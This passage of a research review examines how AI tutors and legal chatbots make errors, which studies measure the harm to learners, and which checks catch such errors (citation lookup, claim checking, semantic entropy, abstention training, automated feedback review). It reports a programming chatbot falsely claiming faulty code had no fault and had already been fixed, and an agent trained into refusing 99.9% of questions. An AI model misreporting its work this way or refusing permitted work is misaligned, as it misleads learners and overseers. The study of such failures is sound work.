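| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 78.0% | 63.5% |

The scores in the first column overstate the models' ability. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset that supplied these conversations contains only wrong student answers, so a tutor that found fault with every answer would score 100%. Locating the mistake is harder, and each of the four models failed to do so at least a fifth of the time.

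Lee and colleagues found that some models tend to find fault. They tested five small open models on a set that also included correct answers. The models recognised 44% of the correct answers as correct when they saw only the student's last message, but 20% when they saw the whole conversation.

Recognizing a wrong answer and naming the misconception behind it were separate skills. The best of the five models chose the right misconception from a list of 55 in 54.5% of cases. Mistral-7B, which was best at telling right answers from wrong ones, was the worst at choosing the misconception, with 25.5% at most. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which one model suggests possible misconceptions, a search finds the closest known ones and another model ranks them. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, this kind of method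 helped the weakest model a great deal but slightly lowered the score of the strongest.

A correct diagnosis may not help if the tutor ignores it. Lee and colleagues told some AI tutors the student's real misconception and gave others a wrong one, and the students' success afterwards barely differed between the two groups. The students were simulated by another model, which may have recovered too easily whatever the tutor did. The tutors had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models may make better use of a diagnosis.

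Larger models have trouble with students' mistakes too, at least in handwritten work. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,030 images of students' written and drawn answers. Every model described the work less accurately when it contained a mistake. The gap was 6 to 10 percentage points after allowing for differences between the maths problems. It remained when a researcher neatly redrew a sample of 336 images, so messy handwriting doesn't explain it.

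The models seem biased towards describing pupils' work as correct. One pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, but a model reported 9, the number in a correct solution. Lucy and colleagues examined four models more closely and found that 29% to 35% of the models' wrong descriptions of mistaken work matched what pupils with correct answers had drawn. Developers mostly select correct mathematics for training, which may encourage this bias. An AI tutor with this bias will overlook mistakes, whereas the small models given whole conversations reported too many. No single adjustment would fix both problems.

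In a real classroom, the tutor also depends on what the student tells it. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), 23 German children aged 9 to 13 worked on exercises in Scratch, a visual programming language, while talking to a voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could see their screens. The tutor missed the error in 61.5% of the 603 turns where there was one to address.

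In a pilot study without children, the same kind of tutor missed only 15.7%. An adult in a quiet room began each pilot conversation by describing the student's error, then asked where it was. The children spoke briefly and mostly responded to the tutor. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Google also updated the model between the studies and a single uncorrected error could count in several turns. But the difference suggests that tests in which an adult describes the problem can greatly overstate how well a tutor will work for a child. Although the children had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong, 9 of the 23 still trusted its answers to always be correct.

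## What tutor errors do to learning

A false statement from an AI tutor may do more harm than the same statement from a reference tool. Four claims support this view. Learners usually know too little to notice the mistake. They trust the tutor, as people generally must when they are being taught. They then practise the mistake in the next exercise, which reinforces it. Nobody in a lesson gains by exposing the mistake, whereas a lawyer who cites a fake case faces an opponent with good reason to look it up. Researchers have tested most of these claims, sometimes by planting errors in a tutor's replies.

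### Whether learners notice

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics that made specific factual errors on purpose. In the study, 177 college students and adult learners worked through practice problems with the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine (Stevens News, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025). Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports, but learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who encountered none.

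Some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, 17 of 36 students said they had not reported every grading error they spotted. But the drop in accuracy suggests that most learners in the chatbot study missed the errors. Learners did the practice problems while they had access to the chatbot, so part of the drop may come from wrong information they put straight into their answers rather than from lasting misconceptions.

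Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is a poor test for beginners, who may know nothing that conflicts with it. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often. Accuracy fell most among learners with little prior knowledge and among women. People who had used chatbots less and those who weren't native English speakers reported fewer errors.

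The chatbot's style also matters. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter replies helped learners detect errors of logic but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners couldn't use the warnings to tell which replies to doubt. They adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

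Knowledge of a subject generally helps people find mistakes in someone else's work, though not necessarily in their own. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, students of high mathematical ability scored significantly higher than average students at finding and correcting logical errors, though only 16 students took part in that experiment.

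### Wrong answers marked right

The most detailed evidence on those mistakes predates AI tutors. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), Li, Hsu and colleagues studied students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois who read short pieces of Python code and described in plain English what each one did. A simple program, not a language model, marked each description right or wrong, with about 87% accuracy. Students also saw correct example answers, whatever their mark.

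To create more errors, the researchers always marked answers to two problems as right and answers to two others as wrong. Students then described slightly altered versions of the same code, for example with "less than" changed to "greater than". The researchers analysed results from 36 students who took an online survey and 29 who worked through the problems in an interview, using a statistical model to estimate how each kind of mark affected a student's chance of getting the altered version right.

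| First answer | Mark it received | Success on the altered version, survey | Success on the altered version, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 16.3% | 28.8% |
| Right | Right | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 36.3% | 61.7% |

Students did worst after a wrong answer that the program had marked right. They spent less time on the feedback, and many skipped the model answers. Even those who read them often decided their own answer was similar enough. In the survey, students recognised a wrong answer as wrong 75% of the time when the program marked it wrong, but only 20% of the time when the program marked it right.

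The results also support the claim that learners go on to practise the mistake. Students gave 91 wrong answers to altered problems after the program had wrongly accepted their first attempt. In 55 of these, they repeated the original mistake or made more mistakes than before.

Rejecting a correct answer also lowered later success in the survey, by even more percentage points, but it did less harm to students' understanding. Of 23 later answers that went wrong after such a rejection, 22 still showed that the student understood the code, and the main problem was vague wording. In the interviews, where students had to explain their thinking, wrongly rejecting an answer did no significant harm.

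Stronger students were not better protected. In the survey, students who expected an A recognised 18% of wrongly accepted answers as wrong, compared with 28% for the rest. Their success rate on the altered version fell from 45% to 19%, while the other students' rate fell from 24% to 11%. Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers. This may explain why prior knowledge helped in the statistics study but not here. Learners can use what they know to judge new information, but they have no reason to reconsider their own answer when a tutor approves it.

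AI tutors can often miss students' mistakes. In the Scratch lessons that Jacobs and colleagues studied, the tutor missed real mistakes nearly eight times as often as it reported nonexistent ones. In some of those misses, it approved the incorrect work, as when it told a child that blocks were nested correctly when they weren't.

### Wrong answers and ready-made answers

The best-known evidence that an AI tutor can harm learning comes from an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported their experiment in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem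 closely resembled a practice problem.

The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. One group had only books and notes. Another had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

| Practice with | Estimated practice score | Estimated exam score |
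|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 17%. When researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. That error rate alone does not show that its errors misled the students.

Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was that GPT Base gave students the answers. Its reasoning errors greatly lowered practice scores but had no significant effect on scores for the matching exam problems, where students should have done worst if they had learned its faulty methods. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. Both patterns suggest that students copied answers, and their most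 common message to GPT Base just asked for the answer.

The published estimates show roughly how much of the harm came from GPT Base's errors. For a problem that GPT Base always got right, its estimated effect on the exam is −3.5 percentage points. Reasoning errors occurred 42% of the time and add 0.42 × −2.9, or −1.2 points. Arithmetic errors occurred 8% of the time and add 0.08 × −9.9, or −0.8 points. The total of −5.5 is close to the measured drop of 5.4 points. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the harm would have remained if GPT Base had never made a mistake.

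That split is uncertain, because none of the three estimates differs from zero at the 5% significance level. The data are compatible with reasoning errors having no effect, or with their lowering exam scores by as much as 11 points for a problem that GPT Base always got wrong. The error rates also come from the researchers' own queries, not from the replies that students saw. Comparing the two tutors doesn't isolate the effect of errors, because GPT Tutor both had the solutions and withheld them from students.

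Still, the experiment weakens the claim that learners practise a tutor's mistakes, because a student who copies a wrong answer without reading it hasn't practised any method. Copying also needs a different remedy, since more accurate models reduce the harm from wrong answers but give students even more reason to copy. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned any less, so their own judgments didn't reveal the problem.

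### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

Accurate help can improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an early experiment with 274 participants, in which learners who received hints from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. According to The Hechinger Report, ChatGPT's solutions were initially wrong about a third of the time, and the researchers, Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari, used techniques to reduce the errors. Even then, 13% of the statistics solutions contained an error.

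In the LearnLM trial in British schools, pupils who got a question wrong received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM supervised by a tutor. According to the assessment company No More Marking, the researchers looked at whether pupils could then answer the same question, whether those who still got it wrong could answer a new one on the same topic, and how all pupils did on the first question of the next unit.

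Pupils who received only the pre-written hints generally did worst. Those with LearnLM did at least as well as those with a human tutor on every measure, and better on the next unit, where 66.2% answered the first question correctly, compared with 60.7%. This is good evidence for supervised AI tutoring but little evidence of how errors affect learning, because the tutors removed the errors they noticed before any pupil saw them.

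A preregistered experiment from November 2026 tested an AI tutor without a human checker. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each participant tried three practice problems. One was about a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate, for which the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback:

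- the correct equation alone
- the equation with a general explanation and a diagram
- the same material plus an AI-written explanation of their own mistake
- a conversation in which Gemini 3.5 Flash asked questions until they found the equation themselves or used up six replies

In the conversations, participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors, or 64%. On harder versions of the practice problems, they then scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two groups that received explanations. They also found the session less frustrating, though it took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit for learning, which makes the result more credible.

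The gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it didn't extend to questions beyond the practised skills. Participants might have gained as much from spending the extra six minutes on more problems with ordinary feedback. Gemini was also given the correct equation, so the experiment didn't test a tutor that has to work out the answer itself.

The personalised explanations produced no detectable benefit over the general one. To explain a particular mistake, a tutor has to diagnose it correctly. If a correct diagnosis adds little, a tutor could avoid some errors by saying less about what the student was thinking and asking for another attempt.

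Results in ordinary schools are more modest. Asher and colleagues summarise Oreopoulos and Low's two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 American middle schools. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the same as for Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Human tutoring typically raises scores by 0.32 standard deviations. Pupils used Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, so they did not often see its good advice or its errors.

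Greater accuracy may not raise these gains much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different model versions, although GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that the tasks rarely needed the stronger model. This is weak evidence because it compares separate studies, but it fits the Turkish result, where the way students used the tool seems to have mattered more than its mistakes.

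### Learning from a tutor's mistakes

Some educators think a tutor's errors can be useful. Lin et al. argue that students can learn from GPT-4's wrong answers by discussing them, working out why they are wrong and correcting them. They cite earlier research in which such exercises especially helped students with little prior knowledge or low grades.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners working on 12 maths problems to receive either no feedback or AI-written feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners who received only correct or only wrong feedback improved significantly more than those who received none. Those who received only wrong feedback also took longer and reported more confusion. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

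The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant improvement. This may be chance, or people may soon learn to distrust a tutor that is always wrong but be less sure what to do with one that is sometimes right. Tutors in real use are mostly right, which makes their occasional errors harder to suspect. The tests before and after the lesson used identical questions, so the gains may not carry over to new ones. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback, but their knowledge didn't significantly change how much they learned from it.

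In the Illinois study, students whose wrong answer the program had accepted had about three times the odds of getting the altered problem right if they realised the answer was wrong. They could see model answers, so they had a correct answer to replace it with. Realising the error helped the stronger students more. One of the weakest interviewees could see that an answer didn't match the model answers but said that reading them helped only "a little bit".

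Students are most likely to learn from an error when they know there is one to find and have a correct answer to compare it with. Having to explain what went wrong probably helps too. A teacher can create these conditions by putting a chatbot's faulty proof on the board and asking the class to fix it, but they are usually missing when a student revises alone with a confident-sounding AI tutor.

### Who would expose the error

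A teacher could check the AI's work, as an opposing lawyer does in court, but may not question it enough. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports an experiment in which teachers reviewed identical student work with scores labeled as coming from either an AI system or another teacher. When the score was too harsh, the gap in fairness that remained after review was 22% larger under the AI label. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

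Students object when an error lowers their marks. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes students who came forward after the tool missed some of their work, usually because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page. The teacher looked at the work and restored the points. Students were also much more willing to challenge the AI than to challenge the teacher. But a student who gets full marks for a wrong answer has no reason to complain and probably doesn't know the answer is wrong.

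Programming students get an independent check on a chatbot's answers because faulty code often fails to run, but this doesn't always help them. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot repeatedly failed to fix the faulty code in an exercise, then eventually claimed that the code had never contained a fault and that the exercise therefore had no solution. In another conversation, a student couldn't understand an error message, and the chatbot insisted it had already solved the problem.

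### Why schools have no record of incidents

Charlotin can count hallucinations in court because judges publish decisions that describe them, but there is no similar public record of tutoring sessions. The conversations usually stay with the supplier or the school, and publishing them may expose a child's private information. If a wrong explanation leads a student to lose a mark in an exam weeks later, the error looks like any other mistake by the student. Teachers can immediately correct the errors they find, as the one with the grading tool did, without reporting them.

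Most documented incidents come from researchers who collected conversations and read them. *EduWild* (2026), a study of how chatbots set up by teachers fail in real use, is probably the closest thing to an incident record. Its categories include missed errors, such as praising a student for writing 7 × 8 = 54, and failures without a false statement, such as teaching before asking what the student has tried.

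Collections of this kind are small, but unlike the court database, they let researchers read every reply. Researchers can then count the correct replies too and calculate an error rate, as Herklotz and colleagues did for the Munich exam, and find errors that nobody complained about. A register that relied on reports from schools would contain many correct answers that a tutor had rejected and very few wrong answers that it had accepted.

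## Ways to prevent and catch the errors

Suppose someone loses a civil case in a US federal court and asks a chatbot how long they have to appeal. They don't mention that they were suing the Department of Veterans Affairs. The chatbot gives three pieces of advice:

- The notice of appeal is due within 30 days of the judgment, under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A).
- If the judge gave you a later date by mistake, you can rely on it, as the Supreme Court held in *Bowles v. Russell*.
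- The deadline stops running if the other side goes bankrupt, as in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

*Varghese* is one of the fabricated cases ChatGPT gave the lawyers in *Mata*. *Bowles* is real, but the chatbot's advice is misgrounded because the case doesn't support it. The judge in *Bowles* gave a man 17 days to file instead of the 14 the rules allowed, and the Supreme Court held that his appeal was too late. The 30-day rule is also real, but applying it here relies on the unstated assumption that no federal agency is a party. A federal agency is a party, so this user has 60 days.

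### Looking up the citation

The simplest check is to search a case database for every citation and compare the names. The *Varghese* citation fails this check immediately. *Who Checks the Citations?* found that AI checkers can also do this well. A supplier can run the search before the user sees the answer and block any citation without a match.

Blocking the citation isn't enough, though, because if the tool deletes *Varghese* but keeps the advice about bankruptcy, the user loses the one clue that something was wrong. The lookup also passes *Bowles* and the 30-day rule because both exist.

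### Comparing the claim with its source

A person or a program has to read *Bowles* to catch its misuse. Software can do this by splitting the answer into separate statements and pairing each with the source it cites. A language model then labels each statement as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or not found in it.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, measured how well models do the labelling. They took 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and had a model write 849 accurate one-line descriptions of them, like those lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. The model then wrote contradicted versions, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissent. For the "not found" claims, it added something plausible that the decision never mentions, such as another precedent. Of the 3,396 claims, half were contradicted,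 a quarter were supported and a quarter were not found. Seven models each received the full decision with one claim at a time.

Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. Together, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that had no basis in the decision ("not found" claims). They did worst on added precedents, labelling only 72% of them correctly on average. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, accepted nearly half of the "not found" claims despite its overall accuracy of 81%.

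This kind of check would probably catch the misuse of *Bowles*, because the opinion contradicts the advice. If the chatbot had cited *Bowles* for a point the Court never discussed, the check would have been more than three times as likely to miss the error.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored best, but it also seems to have written the claims, which may have helped it. The labels are also strict. Many models accepted a claim that one appeal concerned "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", although the decision gives only the section number of the statute. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words aren't in the decision, but few judges would object to them. Only eight claims were misjudged by all seven models, so a second checker from another developer should catch many of the errors that one misses.

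The 30-day advice is harder to check. The rule's text mentions exceptions, so a careful checker might notice that one could apply, but it still wouldn't have the information about whom the user sued. It may also repeat the chatbot's assumption. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that when models judge whether a legal text supports a claim, their most common error is to accept a claim that the text leaves open, apparently by filling the gap with assumptions. Formal logic programs tended to make the opposite error, leaving cases undecided because a condition wasn't explicit. Human annotators disagreed mainly about which claims the text supported and which it left open.

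### When none of the authorities fits

Claim checking starts from a source someone has already chosen. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models decline to choose when none of the options is right, using 5,314 excerpts of US court opinions from the larger CaseHOLD dataset. Each excerpt cites a case but omits the description of that case's holding, and the model has to pick the right description from five. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 items replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

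Six of the models were ordinary text generators. The other four were "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first of these, Jev, in September 2026. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when the right one was there |
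|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text generator | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Text generator | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text generator | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Jev picked a wrong holding least often, but it also rejected about a quarter of the right ones. Gemini balanced these two errors better than any of the decision models, but at a much higher price.

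Combining two models worked better than using either alone. On the items set aside for this test, Gemini gave a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, that fell to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, where a person has to look at an item although the right holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For every 100 items, the second model therefore removes 9 wrong citations and adds 9.7 needless lookups. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless lookup, which it surely is for anything filed in court. A lawyer would have more to review than the 12.7%, because that figure excludes items where the right holding really was missing, and the lawyer would still have to find the right authority for those.

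These were mostly small, cheap models, and Demir ran the text generators on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. Demir also tested only one kind of missing authority, a holding removed from a list, and not overruled cases or cases from the wrong state.

### Comparing repeated answers

Sometimes there is no source to compare with, as in most tutoring conversations. A tool can still ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Simply comparing the words doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

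SE = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a tool asks a model ten times for a case in which bankruptcy paused an appeal deadline. The model names one case four times, another three times, a third twice and a fourth once. The semantic entropy is about 1.28. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

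Across 30 combinations of older models and question sets, the method scored an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Entropy based on wording alone scored 0.69. The method can make small mistakes when grouping answers, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as a disagreement.

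The larger weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 further samples. On these, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing. This is almost true by definition, since the method treats agreement as a sign of knowledge. More worryingly, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, so as models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors are the kind this method misses.

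A different model helps catch consistent errors, because models tend not to share them. When Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of both the answering model and a second model, which improved detection on every model and question set they tried.

False claims in a long answer can also be harder to catch when they follow an earlier one. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of false claims in text by small Qwen models. Semantic entropy was around 30% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. In a legal memo, an invented case name might trigger a warning, while the invented facts and holding that follow it look more certain.

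The method fails almost completely when a question leaves out a necessary condition. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty on 539 questions, each in a complete version and one with a key detail removed. One incomplete question asked which club was the first to win "all three of those tournaments", without naming them. The models usually answered according to the same reading each time, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they simply got wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 94.8% of the complete questions correctly but never asked for the detail missing from the incomplete ones. The instructions demanded a short answer and nothing else, which must have discouraged questions, but many chatbots also have instructions to be brief. A model asked ten times about the appeal could easily reply "30 days" every time, which would give an entropy of zero.

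### Training a model to decline

The methods so far catch errors after the model has made them, but developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If none of the answers is right, any that decline score above the wrong ones, and if one is right, it scores highest. When declining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model soon stops declining.

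On one set of questions with retrieved documents, this training cut Llama 3.1 8B's hallucination rate from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%. An older approach trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it never got right in 256 attempts, but this can make the model give that answer too often. For a Qwen model without retrieval, the older approach cut the average hallucination rate from 61.4% to 11.3%, but accuracy also fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. When trained with the three-part score instead, the same model hallucinated on 12.9% of questions and answered 18.6% correctly.

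The reward for refusing has to be set carefully. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gave a search agent a small fixed reward for refusing to answer. With a reward of 0.05, an agent trained from scratch ended up refusing 99.9% of questions, presumably because its early answers were usually wrong, so refusing earned more. When the agent had some preparatory training first, larger rewards for refusing made its answers more reliable but left more questions unanswered.

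The +1, 0, −1 scheme sets the confidence threshold at only 50%, so a supplier of legal tools would want a higher penalty for wrong answers. That might stop the advice about *Varghese*, if the model has some internal signal that its confidence is low. It wouldn't stop the 30-day advice, because the model's confidence in that familiar rule would be high.

### Asking for the missing fact

To avoid an unstated assumption, the tool has to ask who the other party was or state what it is assuming. Current models don't reliably do either. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study in which models filled in an omitted fact without saying so 41.1% of the time. Incomplete prompts were also twice as likely as complete ones to produce worse results after a change of model or wording, so a tool that handles an incomplete question well today may not do so after its next update.

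Even when a model has the right law, it may lack a fact it needs to decide the case. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) withheld such a fact from legal eligibility cases, and ordinary models decided them anyway. The paper's own method identifies the missing information and answers "inconclusive". *Abstain-R1* (2026) instead trains a model by rewarding it both for declining an unanswerable question and for explaining what is missing. Such an explanation seems more useful than a bare refusal because the user can then supply the missing fact.

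Noticing a gap and asking a good question about it seem to be separate skills. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test built on Chinese civil disputes, a specialised legal model was fairly good at spotting omissions but worse than most general models at asking about them. The marking was lenient, since models had up to two attempts and needed to ask only one relevant, answerable question. *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates legal consultations, found that GLM-5.1's final memos mentioned 77% of the relevant facts, but the model scored only 0.36 out of 1 for asking the follow-up questions a case needed. A memo can therefore look thorough even if nobody asked about the fact that decides the case.

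Asking questions can backfire. *Learning When Not to Decide* cites a medical test in which telling models to ask questions first made their diagnoses 11% less accurate than when they diagnosed immediately. The experiments on false presuppositions also showed that challenging users too often annoys the many whose questions were fine.

Listing assumptions is simpler, because the user doesn't have to reply before getting an answer, but it fails when the list is generic. "This assumes that no special rules apply" is true but useless, whereas "this assumes that no government agency was a party" would have alerted the user.

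The methods would treat the three pieces of advice roughly as follows.

| Method | Invented *Varghese* | Misused *Bowles* | Missing 60-day exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the citation | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Comparing claim and source | Catches it, as there is no source | Usually catches it | Usually misses it |
| Comparing repeated answers | Catches it if the answers vary | Catches it if the answers vary | Misses it |
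| Training to decline | May prevent it | May prevent it | Rarely prevents it |
| Asking or listing assumptions | Misses it | Misses it | Prevents it if the tool picks the right fact |

### Automated review of tutor feedback

Developers can apply the same idea to tutoring, with one model checking another's feedback before the student sees it. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that receives the assignment, the student's work and the tutor's feedback. After the reviewer scores the feedback on 16 points, the system can release the feedback or have the tutor try again. Three of the points concern hallucination, and check whether the feedback misreads the student's work or the assignment, contradicts itself, or gets a fact wrong.

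To test the reviewer, three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback on artificial copies of real computer science assignments. The best version, a GPT-4.1 model with extra training on 100 of them, agreed with the human labels 79.8% of the time. The researchers' own agreement averaged 78.3% on a small shared sample.

The trained reviewer did much worse on hallucinations alone, agreeing with the labels 81.3% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the humans. Most feedback contains no hallucination, so a reviewer could score well by approving everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The trained reviewer's kappa was 0.36 and the humans' was 0.70. A more expensive reasoning model, o3-pro, reached 0.43 with examples in its prompt. That score may be too high, because the researchers could look at o3-pro's labels while deciding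 on theirs.

No students took part, so the study can't show whether the review improves learning. The reviewer also had no information about the course beyond the assignment, so it could catch a misread answer but probably not an explanation that assumes a method the lecturer never taught. Khan Academy's automated judge also misses many errors. For now, automated review is better suited to comparing tutors and filtering out some bad feedback than to guaranteeing that any single reply is correct.

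### Why people approve wrong answers

Courts and suppliers usually treat a human check as the last safeguard. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this safeguard weaker than it sounds. Someone may follow a wrong answer, or may overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it. For example, a lawyer could easily miss a faulty citation if the citation checker shows no warnings.

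An experiment has to compare a machine source with a human one to separate automation bias from ordinary carelessness. The experiment on AI-labelled grades did this, and the label made a significant difference only when the suggested score was too harsh, so the result is evidence of automation bias only for that kind of error.

The studies of learners show larger effects but don't include that comparison. The Illinois programming students seldom noticed that an answer was wrong once the program had marked it right, but they might have trusted a human marker just as much. The law students who used o1-preview also left hallucinations in their work, though the trial can't show whether they trusted the tool too much or ran out of time.

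Having more people check a filing doesn't necessarily prevent errors. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, two colleagues had checked the citations, but the false quotations still reached the court. Each person involved can assume that someone else has read the case.

### The time that checking takes

People also skip checks because checking uses up the time the tool saved. Suppose a brief with 11 citations takes six hours to research and write by hand, and an hour and a half with an AI tool. The tool saves 270 minutes. If it takes 15 minutes to find each source and confirm that it supports the claim, checking all 11 takes 165 minutes, and the lawyer is still 105 minutes ahead. With 18 citations, the saving disappears. (The times are made up, but a lawyer can easily substitute their own.)

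Lawyers who use an automated checker may be tempted to read only the citations it flags, which saves time but lets some errors through. Suppose one brief in ten contains a single unsupported claim, and the checker matches the average model in the New York test, flagging 84.6% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagging 2.2% of sound ones. A lawyer who read only the flagged citations would spend about 5 minutes per brief on them instead of 165, but about 1.5% of briefs would go to court with an unsupported claim that the checker missed.

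Reading everything would catch those, but it would take an extra 160 minutes per brief, or roughly 170 hours for each bad claim caught. If every brief contained one such claim, the figure would fall to about 16 hours. The median payment that Vaquill found in US cases was $3,000, far less than the value of 170 hours of a lawyer's time, and most errors probably go unpunished. A lawyer who considered only their own time and money might sensibly skip the full check. But the client, the opponent and the court bear much of the harm, so courts have good reason to require the reading instead of leaving the decision to each lawyer.

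### Who is able to check

A lawyer can at least answer most of these questions by reading the source. The holding of *Bowles* is in the opinion, which anyone can obtain and a lawyer is trained to read. The lawyer can also ask the client who the opponent was.

A pupil usually has no comparable way to check a tutor's answers. Pupils can test some answers independently, such as by putting a value of x back into an equation or running a piece of code. But no document records why a pupil made a mistake, so the pupil can't check the tutor's diagnosis against one. A textbook may explain the topic correctly, but a pupil who needs a tutor may not understand it well enough to find the flaw in the tutor's explanation. Self-represented litigants are somewhere between lawyers and pupils. They can search for *Varghese* and find no such case, but may struggle to work out what *Bowles* decided.

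The supplier or the school should therefore check an AI tutor's replies before pupils see them. A teacher can't check them all, because if 30 pupils each receive 20 messages in a lesson and each message takes 20 seconds to read, the teacher needs 200 minutes. In the LearnLM trial, human tutors had to approve every message, which works for a trial but would remove much of the saving in ordinary use. It would be more realistic for the supplier to give the AI tutor checked solutions and run automated review on every reply, while teachers read a random sample. The sample has to be random because pupils won't report wrong answers they believed.

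### Warnings and disclaimers

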